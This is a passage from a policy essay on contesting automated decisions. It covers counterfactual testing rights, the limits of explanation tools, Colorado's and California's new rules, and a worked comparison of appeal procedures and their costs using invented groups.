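Most research and regulation focus on opacity, but in the 168 legal disputes Stewart studied, the main obstacle was lack of evidence in 126 (75%) and opacity in only about 7%. These figures can't be used to rank the five failures, because people who never receive a reason are unlikely to sue, and court records don't reliably show whether a winner's file was corrected.

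### A right to test the decision

Stewart calls the proposed right counterfactual interrogation. A person could submit altered inputs and check whether the result changes, without seeing the code. The refused loan applicant would ask the lender to score her again without the debt she had cleared, and a score above the threshold would settle the dispute. In Arkansas, Legal Aid needed a lawsuit and an expert witness to do the same for Ethel Jacobs.

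Courts can already make a company hand over evidence, but only once someone has sued. Stewart wants the right to evidence to apply earlier, in internal appeals and workplace disputes. Stewart presents this as an extension of existing duties, because US credit law already obliges lenders to give reasons and deal with disputed records. Organisations would also learn about defects they had missed.

Companies resist much weaker duties. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, to a Colorado proposal to let people see their final scores, arguing that fraudsters and competitors could use the scores to reverse-engineer a model. Repeated tests would reveal more than a single score. A cap on tests per person would reduce the risk, and for high-risk decisions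 Stewart would grant access through licensed representatives. Using representatives protects the model, but the person again has to find a professional.

In six of the disputes, people challenging online platforms lost despite having full access to evidence about the algorithm, because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from much liability for users' content.

The person also has to know which input to change, which is easy only when the file contains a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues explain why tests prove much less when the file is accurate. They examine three popular tools for explaining a model. Counterfactual explanations find a small change that would reverse the decision. LIME estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the result for cases like the applicant's, and Anchors looks for facts that are enough to produce the result.

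Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. That contradicts common sense, so the model has probably made a mistake, but the mistake may concern people who ask for larger loans and not her. Similarly, if a lender refuses her and approves someone almost identical, one of the two decisions looks wrong, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues call her refusal *somewhere contestable* if, for at least one case within a small distance ε of hers, the actual decision differs from the one that the true probability of repayment warrants. They conclude that explanations of this sort, even combined with sound intuitions, can establish only that a refusal is somewhere contestable. They recommend three other kinds of evidence. A wrong entry or conflicting models can show that the refusal was unwarranted in her own case, and evidence the model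 ignored can even show that she would have repaid. They argue that EU law already gives people rights to some of this evidence. Stewart's tests would therefore be most useful to someone who has a specific correction to try, and finding one first requires a right to see the file.

### Colorado's new law

In 2024 Colorado passed an act to protect people from algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). It never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, one of the new bill's sponsors, called the old law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

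According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), lawmakers dropped a duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures. The first three would have bound a company even if nobody complained. Nobody knows how many errors these three would have prevented, but the new law relies much more on the affected person to act.

That act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A company must give notice that it uses automated technology for important decisions, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the technology materially influences a decision against someone, the company must describe the decision and the technology's role, and explain the person's rights, within 30 days. The loan applicant would learn of the decision, the software's part in it and where to object without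 having to ask.

She would have to ask for everything else. She could request her data, have factual mistakes corrected, and get a review by a trained person who can change the result and does not simply defer to the software. The company owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Her right to correction covers the cleared debt but not the score of 0.73, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

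A person can do more with a company's letter if it is specific. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who filed a comment on Colorado's rules, gives the example of a job applicant in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. If the applicant learns only that the employer considered "employment information", she does not know what to check. If the letter lists four months of relevant experience on her record and a requirement of twelve, she can dispute the record or the way the employer applied the requirement. The first draft of the state's rules, published in August 2026 as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific reason. By Thornhill's standard that is still a list of categories, though the applicant could then request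 the figures.

The act would do little for most of the people in the earlier cases. It excludes content moderation, and it exempts health plans and hospitals covered by federal health privacy law from most of its duties. Its employment provisions apply only to jobs that create or may create an employer-employee relationship, so they probably would not cover a ride-hailing driver who is legally a contractor.

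Someone whose request is ignored cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act in the first financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. That is enough to pursue a few companies but not to follow up individual complaints.

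The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters. They were not yet final in early December, and a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Under the adopted rules, a company must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist the reviewer. Businesses wanted at least a year to prepare, while the privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules.

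### California's opt-out

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. They cover software only if it replaces human decision-making, so they do not apply when a person who understands the output analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, the person affected can't easily see whether such a review took place.

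The business must notify people before using the software and must either let them opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that people can also ask how the software used their information, whatever the outcome.

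| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Software materially influenced the result | Software replaced the human decision |
| What the person must know | That the letter after a refusal offers correction and review | That the notice beforehand offers an opt-out, or that an appeal exists |
| What the person must request | Data, correction, human review | An opt-out or an appeal, and information |
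| What the person must prove | That a recorded fact is wrong, or that the reviewer should decide differently | Nothing to opt out; enough to persuade the reviewer on appeal |

An opt-out is the only right in the table that requires no argument. But people must use it before they know the result, when those who expect approval have little reason to read the notice.

### Seven proposals applied to groups A and B

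Both states leave it to the person affected to start a challenge. The two invented groups used earlier can illustrate how other procedures would change who benefits. Each group received 100 wrong decisions, and 52 of A's and 82 of B's still stood after people had contested them.

| Procedure | A's errors left | B's errors left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 82 | 30 |
| Everyone who contests wins | 40 | 80 | 40 |
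| Each group contests 20 more and wins half | 42 | 72 | 30 |
| Reviewers check a quarter of uncontested decisions | 42 | 62 | 20 |
| Checks before sending remove half of the errors | 26 | 41 | 15 |
| One win corrects an error behind half of the decisions | 26 | 41 | 15 |

**Putting the burden of proof on the decision-maker** helps people whose opponent holds the records, as the Uber drivers found on appeal. Colorado's adopted rules presume that software influenced a decision if it ranked or scored someone and a recruiter saw the output. The employer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter independently examined substantial other information and had the time and authority to disagree. The August draft also put the burden on a company that refused a human review as commercially unreasonable. Under that draft, if a company got data from elsewhere and had no documents to support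 it, the person's word that it was wrong was enough.

Crenshaw argues that the presumption wrongly treats correlation as causation, because it applies even to a careful reviewer who independently reached the same result as the software. The company can protect itself by recording what the reviewer looked at, though keeping this record takes time. Staney doubts that many recruiting teams could currently produce one.

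Even if the agency's burden of proof were so heavy that everyone who contested a decision won, the gap would widen from 30 to 40, because members of A contest three times as many decisions. The burden helps people who do nothing only if the agency has to meet it before the decision takes effect. Robodebt instead put the burden on recipients, and those who never answered the letter received a debt.

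**The decision is suspended during review.** The August draft required this "where possible". Bessey's budget fell by about $68,000 a year, so the cut would amount to about $8,400 of care over a 45-day review. Suspending a correct cut would cost the state that amount, while enforcing a wrong one would leave him without care that a later payment can't replace. Suspension also stops the organisation from gaining by delay.

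Suspending a decision during an appeal doesn't help people who were refused something new, since a lender can't sensibly issue a loan while it reconsiders. Some people would appeal only to gain time, and a platform would have to let a driver it suspected of fraud keep working. Short deadlines, such as Nebraska's ten-day limit, can also restrict suspension to people who act fast.

**One procedure reverses a decision if the decision-maker does not respond in time.** YouTube applies such a rule when rights holders ignore a Content ID dispute, and it works because YouTube can release the claim itself. Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions help users less, because the Centre cannot restore an account. Colorado's August draft set a 45-day limit for reviews but did not reverse the decision if the deadline was missed, so the person would have to rely on the attorney general choosing to act.

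The drawback is that an understaffed agency would grant claims nobody had examined, including bad ones. A surge of AI-written appeals could make this common. Organisations could also avoid the rule by sending everyone a quick standard refusal. To prevent this, the August draft required reasons that addressed the evidence the person had sent.

Under the August draft, the letter had to link directly to the request form, the process had to take as few steps as possible, and people could file for free at any time without opening a new account. A company could check the person's identity but could not charge for the check. These rules would suit an hourly worker who can't phone during office hours.

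Low fees are not enough to even out who appeals. In Cook County, owners in the richest neighbourhoods appeal far more often, even though an appeal to the Board of Review is free. In the invented example, if easier filing leads each group to contest another 20 decisions and win half, both gain ten corrections and the gap stays at 30. The gap falls to 20 if only group B files the extra appeals. Simpler filing therefore narrows the gap when it removes an obstacle that mainly affects group B, such as a form in a language its members do not read.

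**Human reviewers check samples of uncontested decisions.** Suppose a lender has 10,000 uncontested refusals. If reviewers examine 400 chosen at random and find 40 wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 3 percentage points, so roughly 700 to 1,300 of the refusals are wrong. Unlike an appeal statistic, this estimate does not depend on who complained. The same is true of Michigan's review of its automated fraud findings.

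If reviewers checked a quarter of the uncontested decisions in the invented example and caught every error, they would correct 10 errors for A and 20 for B. B gains more because it has more uncontested errors. But reviewers working from the file would not learn that an applicant had paid off a debt the lender still records unless they contacted her. They may also defer to the software. A supervisor in Arkansas who reread an assessment would not have found the mistake about cerebral palsy without recalculating the hours.

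Organisations can also check decisions before sending them. If checks removed half of the errors in each group at random, 50 would remain in each. A's members would contest 30 and win 24, leaving 26. B's would contest 10 and win 9, leaving 41, a gap of 15. If the checks instead caught all 20 glaring errors and 30 others, the gap would fall only to about 19, because B's members contest only glaring errors and would have none left to contest. In Cook County, unequal appeals did not undo the gain from better first valuations.

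**One successful challenge corrects the same error for everyone affected.** After each reversal, the organisation would work out whether the cause was particular to that person, such as a mistyped income, or shared, such as a faulty formula. If it was shared, the organisation would find the other people affected and decide their cases again. If one fault caused half of each group's errors, a single successful challenge would correct all 50 of those errors in each group and close the gap between the groups for that fault. People would still have to contest the other 50 individually, as before, leaving 26 uncorrected for A and 41 for B.

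This is practical with software because an organisation can rerun a corrected program on its stored records. Colorado's act requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years, and these may include the version of the software used. But the August draft did not require a company to rerun anyone else's case. In one of its examples, a landlord's software wrongly predicts that a reliable tenant will not pay. If an audit finds a fault, the landlord has to reconsider that tenant, but the draft does not mention other people the software assessed.

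The main objection to correcting every case affected by a shared fault is the cost. The size of Robodebt's refunds suggests why a department might prefer to lose one case at a time. An organisation facing such a bill has a reason to settle quickly or describe a shared fault as a one-off mistake, so someone outside it should decide whether the fault was shared. Recalculation can also leave some people worse off, unless they are allowed to keep what they gained from the fault, as Bessey's lawyers have asked.

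If organisations published contest and win rates by group, outsiders could see who never files, as they already can for Chicago's neighbourhoods but not for Uber's drivers. Starting in 2028, the attorney general will report annually under Colorado's act on enforcement actions and how long companies had to correct violations, but not on how many people asked for a review or won. Companies could easily supply those numbers, since the August draft required them to record the result of every review.

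Rates can mislead without an estimate of errors, as B's high win rate does, but publishing the results of random checks beside them would solve this. Organisations would also need data on income, race or disability that many do not hold and some people would rather not give. Publishing figures for very small groups could identify individuals.

### Costs and frivolous claims

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) told Colorado that if every shift change carried a right to human review, companies would spread their staff thinly over trivial requests and have less time for people who had lost their jobs. This is a serious point, and the act partly meets it by excluding routine scheduling that does not materially affect pay or access to work. The August draft also weighed the harm to the person against the cost of review and the company's size. It presumed that a review was reasonable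 where a severe and irreversible decision denied someone a basic need such as housing. For a refused store credit card, a reviewer could simply confirm that the software had worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold. The loan applicant who would have repaid despite a poor score could lose such a review, even if the reviewer was sympathetic.

There is some evidence for the fear of more claims. Australia's Fair Work Commission is struggling with a caseload that AI has helped increase, so people with good cases wait longer. But a losing complaint isn't necessarily frivolous. The Nebraska families, for example, proved mistakes and still lost. Companies can also reject abusive requests without making the process harder for everyone. The August draft let them refuse a data request if they had a documented, good-faith belief that it was fraudulent or abusive.

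Whether more complaints are worth their cost depends on what is at stake. Suppose a review costs $50 in staff time and one in five additional complaints succeeds, so that each correction costs $250. That is more than the $136 that patients saved on average by contesting denied claims, but little compared with a typical Robodebt demand or a year of home care. The organisation should usually bear this cost, because otherwise it saves money on checking while the people it misjudges suffer from its errors. The EU's dispute bodies already charge platforms rather than users, although platforms then pay for weak complaints too.

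Random checks attract no frivolous claims, but they are expensive if reviewers correct only the errors they find. The lender's 400 checks would cost $20,000, or $500 for each of the 40 errors found. If one fault caused half of the lender's estimated 1,000 errors, and the lender corrected all of those as well as the 20 or so others found in the checks, it would correct about 520 decisions for less than $40 each, plus the cost of running the software again.
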